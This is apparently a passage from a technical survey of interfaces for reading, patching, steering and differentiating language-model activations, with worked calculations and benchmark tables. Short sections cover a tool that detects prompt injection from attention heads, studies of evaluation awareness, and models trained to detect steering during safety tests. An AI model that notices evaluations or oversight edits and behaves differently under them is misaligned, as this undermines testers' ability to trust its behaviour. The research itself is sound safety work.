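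*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes a mechanism that is hidden when the heads' outputs are added together. When the model continues text with a fixed line width, it has to predict where each line ends. Several heads compare the number of characters so far in the current line with the width of earlier lines. As the space runs out, each head's output varies almost along a straight line, and one head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The sum of the heads' outputs follows a two-dimensional curve on which every number of remaining characters has its own place. A researcher with only the block's output would find the curve but not how the model builds it. The study also used the heads' query and key matrices, so it needed access to some of the weights too.

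### What head-level reads cost

In the illustrative model, each head adds a vector of 4,096 numbers to the residual stream, which takes 8,192 bytes at two bytes per number. Returning the vectors from all 64 heads takes 64 × 8,192 = 524,288 bytes per token per layer, or about 31 GB across all layers for a 1,000-token prompt.

The same information also comes in a much smaller form. Each head's result is 64 numbers long until a matrix called the output projection maps it back to the residual stream. Before that step, the results of all 64 heads together take up 8,192 bytes, the same as one residual-stream vector. To turn these into what each head adds to the stream, the researcher needs the output projection, which takes up 34 MB per layer. As with the unembedding matrix, a provider can keep it and do the multiplication itself. For head attribution, the provider can return a single number per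 head, such as the head's contribution to the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

A researcher can patch a head without the matrix by replacing 64 numbers from one run with 64 from another and letting the model continue its computation. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) gives another reason to intervene at this hook point. Many current models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, so changing a shared value affects all of them. Each head's results are still separate just before the output projection.

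### Why servers don't have the attention pattern

For a 100,000-token prompt, the full table of attention weights for one head has 10 billion entries and takes up 20 GB. A simple implementation of attention writes this table to memory. Fast servers instead use a fused kernel, a single GPU program that covers every step from the scores to the head's result. The best-known one, FlashAttention, works through the table one tile at a time in fast on-chip memory. *Block Sparse Flash Attention* (2025) notes that the result is exact even though the full table of scores is never stored. Softmax divides by a total over a whole row, so the kernel rescales its running result as it processes more tiles, and it overwrites the old ones. According to *FlashAttention-2* (2023), avoiding the large tables cuts memory use by a factor of 10 to 20, depending on the length of the text.

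Such a server therefore has no stored attention pattern to copy and return. It also has no hook point for overwriting one, so Oh and Demberg's last test would not run on it unchanged.

One solution is to turn off the fused kernel. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains how to switch between attention methods without reloading the model. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) describes a compromise for models that process images, with standard attention only in the layers that connect text to the image and FlashAttention in the others. Returning everything is slow, though. When Yu and colleagues read all 325 hook points of a model, including attention patterns, while it processed prompts, the run took roughly seven to eight times as long. Reading only a small set of hook points added 13% to 32% to the run time.

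A server can also keep the fused kernel and recompute the pattern for selected heads from their queries and keys. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does this to detect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model is processing. Its example configuration lists 41 heads and saves only the last token's query. If those heads attend little to the user's original instruction, the prompt is suspicious. In the illustrative model, one head's keys for 1,000 tokens take 128 kB, and they are already in the KV cache. The recomputation has to include every step the model applies to queries and keys, such as the rotation that many models use to encode a token's position. Yu and colleagues also found that reading queries and keys in bfloat16, unlike reading values or head results, slightly changed the output of a small Qwen model, because the extra copy stopped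 the compiler from merging some steps.

Some questions need only a summary of the attention pattern. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) describes a modified FlashAttention that returns the total weight each token receives from all the others. For a 1,000-token prompt, that is 1,000 numbers per head instead of the million in the full pattern.

### Expert routing

Many large models replace the MLP block with a mixture of experts, a set of smaller networks of which only a few process each token. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, give the usual formula. A router multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix W_r to get one score per expert, and softmax turns the scores into weights g. The layer then runs the k experts with the highest weights and adds up their outputs:

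y = Σ g_i(x) · E_i(x), summed over the chosen experts

Subtracting residual-stream vectors gives the layer's output y, but not which experts produced it. Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features to predict the choice of experts in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and reached a macro-F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect prediction for every expert. The features lose some of the information in the residual vector, so reading the vector directly could give better predictions. With the router's weight matrix W_r, a researcher could calculate the choice almost exactly from the router's input. The matrix takes up only about 1 MB per layer for 128 experts and a width of 4,096. More simply, the server could return the numbers of the chosen experts, at one byte each.

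Researchers disagree about whether such data shows that experts specialize narrowly. Lasy and colleagues took the 20 features that best predicted each expert in gpt-oss-20b and grouped them by meaning. The features fell into an average of 11.3 groups per expert, compared with about 16.6 under random assignment, so an expert seems to handle a mixture of loosely related topics. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues instead that each expert has nearly a single meaning in models that use a very small fraction of their experts per token.

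## Changing activations during a run: patching, ablation and steering

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Testing that requires write access to the activations, and interfaces differ in which changes they allow. An interface that can only add a fixed vector at one layer supports some methods but not others.

### Activation patching

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a good model continues with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it continues with "Rome". Here the Eiffel Tower prompt is the clean prompt and the Colosseum prompt is the corrupted one. Both need the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. The method takes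 three runs:

1. The researcher runs the clean prompt and saves the activations.
2. They run the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. They run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with the value saved from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point from the replaced value.

The usual measure is a logit difference, in this case the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". A normalised score places the patched run on a scale set by the other two:

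score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. The researcher copies the residual stream after layer 20, at the last token of the landmark's name, from the clean run into the corrupted run, and the difference rises to 2.6. The score is (2.6 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.8, so this one vector restores 80% of the preference for "Paris". If the same replacement at the token "is" gives a difference of −2.3, the score is 0.1.

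The score becomes unreliable when the two prompts give similar results. If the clean and corrupted runs differ by 0.1, a meaningless change of 0.05 produces a score of 0.5. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters in words, therefore kept only prompt pairs with a gap above 0.5 and a positive difference on the clean prompt.

A patch can also score well by damaging the model. In the example, a patch that gave "Paris" and "Rome" equal logits would bring the difference from −3 to 0, for a score of 0.43, without restoring any knowledge of the Eiffel Tower. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise checking each answer's logit separately, so an interface should return both logits and not only their difference. They still prefer the logit difference to probabilities, because a component that adds 2 to a logit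 may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

The parts of a model that patching identifies depend on how the two prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Colosseum is in" as the prompt to patch into. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt locates the parts that represent the language, which may have nothing to do with recalling the city.

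### How many runs patching takes

A typical experiment repeats the third run for each location tested. In the illustrative model, patching the residual stream after each of the 60 layers at each position of a 20-token prompt takes 60 × 20 = 1,200 forward passes. Patching each attention head separately, at all positions together, takes 60 × 64 = 3,840 passes.

Patching one pair of prompts takes little compute, since 1,200 passes over 20 tokens process 24,000 tokens, about the length of a long report. But Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 prompts when they patched attention heads, and at 3,840 passes per prompt that comes to 1.92 million passes. Gradient-based approximations exist to avoid running so many passes.

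Little data has to cross the network. The 1,200 clean vectors take up about 10 MB, and the researcher never has to download them if the server keeps them between runs. Each patched run returns two logits. But 1,200 separate calls to a remote server would be slow, so an interface for patching should accept many patches in one request.

### Ablation, and the direction of a patch

The procedure above, called denoising, copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the answer. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run, called noising or resample ablation, tests whether the model needs the clean activations to keep its answer.

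Noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose a component produces the right answer only if heads A and B both supply their information. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the answer, because B still has its corrupted value, but noising A breaks it. If either head is enough, denoising A restores the answer, and noising A has no effect because B still supplies the information. The copying heads in GPT-2 small behave somewhat like the second case, since other heads take over when they fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research in which such backup components made up for about 70% of a lost effect, so a head that normally adds 1 to the logit difference would seem to add only 0.3.

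Successful denoising also doesn't mean that the patched component produces the answer alone. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Restoring only the neuron's clean activation brings back the answer, because that activation already includes the information the head copied. Noising identifies both the head and the neuron.

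Zero ablation and mean ablation need no second prompt. Zero ablation sets an activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset.

| Method | Replacement value | What a large effect shows |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Clean value, in the corrupted run | This activation is sufficient to restore the answer |
| Noising (resample ablation) | Corrupted value, in the clean run | The model needs whatever differs between the prompts here |
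| Mean ablation | Average over many texts | The model needs something specific to this prompt here |
| Zero ablation | Zeros | The model needs something here, perhaps only the activation's usual level |

Mean and zero ablation remove everything particular about the activation. If the model then fails to output "Rome", the ablation may have removed information about the landmark, or the information that the text is in English. Zero is also an arbitrary value. If a head adds nearly the same vector to every text, later layers may rely on that constant, and zeroing the head can disrupt them even though its output carries almost no information about the prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' replies, recommends zero ablation only when no contrasting pair of prompts is available.

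### Steering

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the model writes its reply:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets the strength and direction of the change. The server usually makes the same change at every token, including each new one it generates, but the change may not apply to tokens taken from the KV cache.

The simplest way to get v is to take the difference of means that also serves as a probe. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026) used it to study whether models behave as though someone is testing them. They took 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:", read the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, and averaged the differences. They then rescaled the result to the average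 length of an activation at that layer, so that α = 1 adds a vector about as long as the activation.

Heidari and colleagues tried values of α between −1 and 1, where negative values push towards "AI evaluator". They gave the models 1,000 prompts from a test of honesty, and another language model scored each reply from 0 to 3 for signs that the model being tested knew it was being evaluated. Without steering, at least 93.9% of replies from each model scored 0. Steering towards "AI evaluator" raised the average by between 0.2 and 1.5 points, depending on the model. Steering the other way could hardly lower scores that were already near zero. At some layers and strengths, Qwen3-32B returned empty replies, which the team left out of the averages.

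The probe built from the same vector had poorly predicted which replies would mention evaluation, with a correlation below 0.19 at every layer. So write access revealed an influence that read access had not. But a vector built from prompts about an "AI evaluator" might simply make the model write more about evaluators, which the scoring model would count as awareness.

A larger α produces more of the concept but makes the reply worse, so researchers try several strengths on some prompts and score the best one on others. A run with α = 0 is a useful control. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes adding a vector at layer 40 and using the α = 0 run to measure any difference between the researchers' own copy of the model and the server that produced the original replies.

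### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

The largest comparison, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), covers 500 concepts on two sizes of Gemma 2. It asked the models to follow ordinary instructions while each method pushed them to include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. For each concept, the team tested 14 steering strengths on five instructions and scored the best strength on another five.

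| Method | Average score | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | Text |
| LoReFT, a trained edit to activations | 0.741 | Gradient and write access |
| LoRA, a small trained addition to the weights | 0.615 | Weights, or a fine-tuning service |
| ReFT-r1, a single trained direction | 0.543 | Gradient and write access |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | Read and write access |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | Write access and an existing SAE |
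| Linear probe's weights | 0.098 | Read and write access |

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best and required no special access. The methods also ranked very differently for steering than for detection. The linear probe and the difference of means detected concepts almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.940 and 0.942, but the probe scored less than half as much as the difference of means when used as a steering vector. A good probe direction may therefore be a poor choice for steering.

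In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underrated SAEs because it relied on poor feature descriptions. They matched features of Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the best-matching pairs and tuned α for each. On several forums, steering with these features did about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. The comparison is somewhat biased towards SAEs, since it leaves out concepts for which no feature matched well. Tuning α separately is unlikely to explain the improvement, because Wu and colleagues report doing that too. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" to a model and think it is useful in research, where it can be used to test whether a feature's label is right.

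Average scores also hide variation. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), the effect of steering can change substantially with the concept, prompt template, dataset and layer. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites evidence that a vector can have the opposite effect on some inputs. If a provider allowed steering at only one layer, researchers could not tell whether a failure came from the vector or the layer.

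### The least write access each method needs

| Method | Least write operation | Other access |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Add one fixed vector at one layer | Text output, and read access to build the vector |
| Zero ablation | Set an activation to zero | Logits of the two answers |
| Mean ablation | Set an activation to a stored average | Read access on a sample of texts, and the two logits |
| Activation patching | Set one position to any chosen value | Read access to the other run, and the two logits |
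| Path patching | Set many activations in one run | Read access to each head, and the two logits |
| Clamping an SAE feature | Change an activation by an amount that depends on its value | The SAE, and text or logits |

Ko and colleagues provide the simplest kind of steering tool for vLLM, in which each request can set the vector, the strength and the layers. With one extra setting for the token position, such a tool could also patch. If the activation is h in the corrupted run and g in the clean run, a researcher who can read both can add g − h to get h + (g − h) = g, apart from rounding. This works for a single patch because the researcher knows h in advance. With patches at two layers, the first patch changes the activation at the second layer, so adding a difference calculated beforehand would give the wrong value there, and the interface has to overwrite activations instead.

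Path patching routinely runs into this problem. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a head in layer 20 directly affects the query of a head in layer 40. Replacing the first head's output also changes the heads in between, which could pass the effect on. The usual procedure therefore holds all 19 × 64 = 1,216 heads in layers 21 to 39 at their original values and records the query that the later head computes. Another run writes only that query into the later head, and the change in the logits measures the effect of the path.

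Clamping sets one SAE feature to a chosen value and leaves the others as they were. Jørgensen and Hansen describe it in four steps. The SAE encodes the activation x as a list of feature values, the code sets one of them to α, and the SAE decodes the list back into a vector. The code then adds the error, the part of x that the SAE had failed to reproduce. Without this last step, even an unedited activation would change. Because decoding is linear, the four steps reduce to

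x ← x + (α − z)d

where z is the feature's current value and d is its decoder vector, the direction it writes in. If z is 40 and the target is 300, the server adds 260d. The amount depends on z, which is different at every token. For the tokens of a fixed prompt, a researcher could read the activations, calculate the additions and send them back. For generated tokens, that would take a new request at every step.

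The practical solution is to run code on the server. NNsight, from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, lets a researcher's code calculate a new value there, between the getter and the setter. A provider that doesn't want to run outsiders' code could offer clamping as a built-in operation. For the common type of SAE that compares each feature with its own threshold, the user would upload two vectors and three numbers, about 16 kB. Wu and colleagues note that TopK SAEs, which keep only the strongest features, need the whole encoder. For 131,072 features in the illustrative model, that is about 1.1 GB.

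### The off-distribution objection

All these methods can put a model into a state that no real text would produce. The output may then show how the model reacts to that state but little about how it normally works.

Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words instead of choosing a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared the two approaches on factual questions in GPT-2 XL and found that the effect of the middle MLP layers peaked two to five times as high with noise as with a replaced name. In GPT-2 small, noise also made head 0.10 seem to harm the model's answer to the "Mary and John" task. On ordinary prompts that head helps by attending to the first "John" when it reaches the second, but the noise largely destroyed this attention pattern. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words, though they call their evidence tentative.

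Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a small example of how a patch can mislead. Three units feed into a score, and a positive score means class A. The third unit gives 0 on every natural input of both classes. The researcher adds the difference between the class averages to an input from class B. The first two units still give 0, but the third gives 0.5, and the network outputs class A. The experiment appears to confirm that the difference vector carries the class, but the output changed because of the third unit, which is inactive on natural inputs.

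Larger changes carry more of this risk. Adding a steering vector that is perpendicular to the activation and equally long makes the result √2, or about 1.4, times as long as the original activation. With a steering vector one-fifth as long (α = 0.2), the increase is only 2%. Copying a whole vector from another prompt is less risky because a real text produced that vector, although the activations around it come from a different text. Replacing only a few entries is riskier than replacing the whole vector, since the mixture may match no natural activation.

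Researchers can check whether an edit produces unnatural activations by comparing the edited activations with a sample of natural ones from the same hook point. Grant and colleagues did this for three common methods, and each time the edited activations differed from natural ones more than two natural samples differed from each other. They add that such a gap doesn't make a result wrong, because the edit is harmless if the direction in which the activation moved has no effect on the next layers. A stronger check is to move the edited activation back to the nearest point in the range of natural ones and repeat the run. In the worked example, this removes the effect. Researchers can also repeat the edit on other prompts, because an edit that seems harmless on one prompt may change the answer on another. The first two checks need read access to a sample of natural activations, so an interface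 that lets users steer without reading would rule them out. Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful edits from harmless ones.

Models can also learn to detect edits to their activations. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes seven models fine-tuned to report when a vector had entered their activations and which concept it stood for. The best detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts absent from its training and gave no false alarms on unedited runs. Detecting the vectors did not help the models resist them, and on a test of factual questions the models followed the steering more often than before fine-tuning. The result doesn't show that models without this training detect steering, but it does mean that evaluators who steer a model during a safety test can't assume it won't detect the change.

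## Computing gradients: attribution patching, integrated gradients and optimisation

Patching every attention head in the illustrative model on 500 pairs of prompts takes 1.92 million forward passes. With gradient access, a researcher can estimate the same effects from 1,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes. This works because one backward pass gives the gradient at every activation.

### What a gradient interface takes and returns

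A request for gradients specifies a prompt, an objective and hook points. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", the objective could be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and the hook points could be the residual stream after every layer. The server runs the prompt forward, computes the objective, runs the backward pass and returns a gradient vector for each token at each hook point, the same size as the activation there. It should also return the activations, because most methods multiply the gradient by a difference between activations.

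A backward pass starts from a single number, so a researcher who wants separate gradients for the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" needs two backward passes.

A provider could offer a fixed menu of objectives, such as weighted sums of logits, but some researchers will want others, such as a measure of how far the whole output distribution has moved. The chain rule lets the provider support any differentiable function of the logits without running the user's code. The user requests the full logits, locally computes the objective's derivative with respect to each one, and uploads the list of derivatives, which is about 200 kB. The server then starts the backward pass from that list. Some methods start from an internal value, such as a probe's score, so the interface should accept a starting list at any hook point.

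For a 1,000-token prompt, the gradients of the residual stream take up 490 MB, the same as the activations. If the user wants only a score for each site, the server can do the multiplication and return 60,000 numbers, about 240 kB.

### Attribution patching

Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching in 2022 as a fast approximation to activation patching. Let M be the objective, and h the activation at one site. Activation patching runs the corrupted prompt with h_clean in place of h_corrupted and measures the change in M. If the change in h is small, M changes by roughly its slope times that change. An activation has many entries, so the estimate adds up the slope times the change for each of them:

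M(h_clean) − M(h_corrupted) ≈ (h_clean − h_corrupted) · g

Here g is the gradient of M at h_corrupted. Suppose an activation has two entries, with values (3, 1) in the clean run and (1, 2) in the corrupted run, and g is (2, −0.5). The difference is (2, −1), so the estimated effect is 2 × 2 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 4.5.

The clean run gives h_clean at every site, the corrupted run gives h_corrupted, and one backward pass through the corrupted run gives g. These two forward passes and one backward pass cover every layer, head, neuron and position that the interface exposes. In the Eiffel Tower example from the previous section, patching one vector raised the logit difference from −3 to 2.6. Attribution patching would estimate that increase of 5.6, and the effects at all other sites, without a patched run.

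Attribution patching needs no write access, but it needs the activations from both the clean and corrupted runs at the same hook points. To estimate the effect of noising, which puts corrupted values into the clean run, the researcher takes the gradient at the clean run rather than the corrupted one.

### When the slope is misleading

The estimate assumes that the slope is constant from h_corrupted to h_clean. Attention often breaks this assumption. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that softmax becomes a sigmoid when only one key changes, so an attention weight can rise steeply and then level off.

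Suppose a score is 0 in the corrupted run and 6 in the clean run. The sigmoid turns these into attention weights of 0.5 and 0.998, so the true change is 0.498. The slope of a sigmoid at x is sigmoid(x) × (1 − sigmoid(x)). At 0 the slope is 0.25, so the estimate is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, which is three times the true change and larger than any attention weight can be. At 6 the slope is only 0.00247, so the estimate is 0.015, about 3% of the true change. A researcher who took the gradient at the clean run would probably discard this head as unimportant.

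Integrated gradients use the average slope along the path from one value to the other. With four steps, the researcher divides the path from 0 to 6 into four equal parts and takes the slope at the middle of each:

| Score | Slope |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.2179 |
| 2.25 | 0.0863 |
| 3.75 | 0.0224 |
| 5.25 | 0.0052 |

The average is 0.083, and multiplying it by 6 before rounding gives 0.498, which matches the true change to three decimal places. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) notes that the original code for a popular version of the method takes gradients at the end of each step rather than the midpoint. The error shrinks in proportion to the number of steps with endpoints, and with the square of that number with midpoints. In the sigmoid example, four endpoints give 0.311, compared with the true change of 0.498.

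No prompt produces the intermediate values, so the server has to write each one into a run before computing the gradient. Integrated gradients therefore need write and gradient access in the same run. The objection that patching can push a model off-distribution applies to them too.

Researchers can check the result without further runs, using a property called completeness. The integral of the gradient along a path equals the difference in the objective between its two ends, so the attributions of all the entries should add up to that difference. Suppose a researcher moves the residual stream after layer 20, at all positions together, from its corrupted to its clean values. The model gives its clean output at the end of the path, so in the Eiffel Tower example the attributions should add up to 4 − (−3) = 7. If they add up to 5, the researcher needs more steps.

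Passing this check means that the integration was accurate, but the method can still divide the total among the parts in a misleading way. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues showing that methods that pass the check and are also linear can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to local changes in its input.

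Integrated gradients are unnecessary for measuring one site's total effect, since a single patched run gives the exact answer. They are useful for dividing an effect among thousands of neurons or sparse features, because patching would need a separate run for each one.

### Repairs to attribution patching

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how attribution patching misses important components. People use the method because large models have so many activations to test. In Chinchilla 70B, one of the company's language models, the researchers count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt.

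The improved version, AtP∗, has two repairs. One deals with the flat parts of the sigmoid. It recalculates the attention weights with the patched query or key, then multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient at the weights, instead of relying on the gradient at the query or key. In the example, the recalculation gives the true change of 0.498, and the straight-line approximation applies only to the rest of the model. In a test on Pythia 12B, most of the improvement came from this repair.

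The other repair, GradDrop, deals with effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a head raises the objective by 5 directly and lowers it by 4 through a later layer, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the effect through the later layer by a quarter, the estimate is 5 − 5 = 0. GradDrop runs another backward pass for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer's output. When it blocks the layer that carries the −5, the estimate is 5. It then averages the absolute estimates over all the layers. In the 60-layer model this gives the head a score of about 0.08, which is far below the true effect but enough to rank the head above components with no effect.

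Kramár and colleagues patch components exactly, starting with those that have the largest attribution patching estimates. They then patch random groups of the remaining components to bound the chance that they have missed a large effect. Both steps require write access, although computing the estimates does not.

Other work extends the method from components to edges, the connections from one component's output to a later component's input. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), even GPT-2 small has about 10,000 edges, and exact patching needs a forward pass for each. Edge attribution patching multiplies the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input. The version with integrated gradients averages that gradient over steps between the clean and corrupted input embeddings. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*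 (2025) describes using five steps. Interpolating the embeddings covers all layers in the same runs. Interpolating each layer's activations separately is more precise, but the compute required scales with the number of steps times the number of layers, according to *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits.

For the illustrative model, with one pair of prompts, the methods compare as follows:

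| Method | Passes | Access besides reads and plain gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of every head | 3,840 forward | Write access instead of gradients |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | None |
| Recalculated attention weights | Less than 2 more forward passes' worth of compute | Queries, keys, and gradients at the attention weights |
| GradDrop | 60 more backward | Blocking the gradient at a chosen layer |
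| Integrated gradients over embeddings, 5 steps | About 5 forward and 5 backward | Write access at the embeddings |
| Integrated gradients over activations, 5 steps | About 300 forward and 300 backward | Write access at every layer |
| Relevance patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | Changed rules for the backward pass |

The attention repair conflicts with fast serving because a fused kernel never stores the attention weights and therefore has no hook point for returning their gradient.

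### How well the estimates agree with exact patching

Relevance patching replaces the gradient with a quantity from a backward pass that follows different rules. For example, normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size, which itself depends on the vector. The ordinary gradient includes that dependence, while relevance patching treats the divisor as a constant. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared both methods with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts for the "Mary and John" task. The table shows the correlation with exact patching, first for attribution patching and then for relevance patching:

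| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

For MLP outputs, relevance patching is much more accurate than plain attribution patching, which was no better than noise on GPT-2 large. But on the biggest model, Qwen2 7B, relevance patching agreed only moderately with exact patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that it identified circuits of sparse features in Pythia 70M about as well as integrated gradients with ten steps. Relevance patching requires changing how the server differentiates certain operations, which an interface that returns ordinary gradients doesn't allow. Attribution graphs require a similar change, in which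 the backward pass treats nonlinear parts of the model as fixed.

A method that finds circuits well can still be bad at estimating the effects of single components. GIM, described in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), also changes the backward pass, including how it treats softmax. Zhang and Wang (2026) tested it on individual components in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, and it did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. They add that GIM was designed to find circuits of edges, so this result doesn't count against it for that purpose.

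In their main comparison, Zhang and Wang measure the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The "names" task is again "Mary and John", and in the "facts" task models complete factual statements.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, 10 steps | Second-order correction, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
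| Gemma 2 2B, names | 16.5% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | Not run | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | Not run | 48.7% |

The second-order correction also accounts for how the slope changes along the way, which requires the server to differentiate the backward pass itself. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from the rest of the network's response to the patch and very little from curvature at the patched component. In GPT-2, exact patching ranked head 4.11, which helps detect that a name has occurred twice, 7th. Attribution patching ranked it 27th, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

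In the results on facts, an error of about 41% remains, even though integrated gradients with enough steps equal the exact effect of a single component by definition. Two different methods also give almost the same wrong value. This suggests a mismatch between how the study measured the patches and how it measured the gradients, more than a shortage of steps.

The computation is also hard to justify for anyone with write access. By Zhang and Wang's count, the single-step correction takes two backward passes per head, whereas patching that head exactly takes one forward pass. The correction makes more sense on an interface that provides gradients but doesn't allow writes.

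A later paper by the same group, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), uses exact patches instead. The method patches 256 neurons per layer, made up of a sample from across the range of estimates and the neurons with the largest estimates. It then adds the sample's median error to the estimates of all the unpatched neurons. On Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time on exact patches alone. The sample has to be representative. Using the errors of only the neurons with the largest estimates increased the average error in eight of nine settings. Errors measured on some prompts also don't always carry over to others. Reusing them cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on facts, but raised it by 52% for one model on the names task.

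### Learning masks, directions and steering vectors

Researchers can also use gradients to train a few new parameters inside a frozen model. They choose an objective, compute its gradient with respect to those parameters, adjust the parameters slightly and repeat this hundreds or thousands of times.

A learned mask gives each component a number α between 0 and 1. The component's output becomes α times its own value plus (1 − α) times its value on another prompt, so α = 1 leaves the component unchanged and α = 0 patches it completely. In Matryoshka attribution, each component has a trainable score, and α is the sigmoid of that score plus a constant. Each step draws a random budget k, sets the constant so that the α values add up to k, and then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. The components that matter most end up with the highest scores, whatever the budget.

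Arora and colleagues reported that their method ranked first on the leaderboard of the MIB benchmark, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score averages the logit difference over circuits of many sizes, scaled so that a circuit that reproduced the full model exactly at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the chosen components produce a much larger logit difference than the whole model does, which happens when a method leaves out the components that work against the answer. Arora and colleagues point out this problem and propose a second measure that favours small circuits that still choose the right answer. On that measure, their method was better than integrated gradients for some types of component and slightly worse for others.

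A mask needs little data transfer if the server holds the activations. The gradient with respect to α is the difference between the component's own value and its replacement, multiplied by the gradient at that component. This is the formula for attribution patching, evaluated in a partly patched run. For the 3,840 heads and 60 MLP blocks of the illustrative model, the user would upload 3,900 mask values and download 3,900 gradients at each step. However, the server must be able to change every component in one run and differentiate that run.

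Distributed alignment search, developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, looks for a direction in an activation that carries a particular variable, such as the city where a landmark stands. It patches only along a direction v of length 1:

h′ = h + (v · d)v

Here h is the activation for the Colosseum prompt, and d is the activation for the Eiffel Tower prompt minus h. Training adjusts the direction v until the patch changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris" and makes the matching change for many other pairs of landmarks. The researcher then tests v on pairs not used in training. The simplest version uses one direction, and others use several.

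The researcher can do this training on their own computer with ordinary read, write and gradient access at one site. They read both activations, upload h′ and receive the gradient g at h′. The chain rule gives the gradient with respect to v as (v · d)g + (v · g)d. Each step takes one request, with about 8 kB uploaded and 8 kB returned per patched vector.

Optimising a steering vector v is simpler still, because if the server adds v to the activation at every token, the gradient with respect to v is the sum of the gradients with respect to those activations. The objective is usually the log-probability of replies that show the desired behaviour. In the AxBench comparison, a trained direction steered much better than a difference of means, but not as well as a plain request in the prompt.

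Optimisation makes the off-distribution problem worse. In the three-unit example from Grant and colleagues, an averaged difference vector happened to change the output through a unit that natural inputs never activate. A direction trained to change the output is more likely to rely on such a unit, because training favours any direction that works. Researchers should test a trained direction on new prompts and compare the edited activations with natural ones.

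### The J-space

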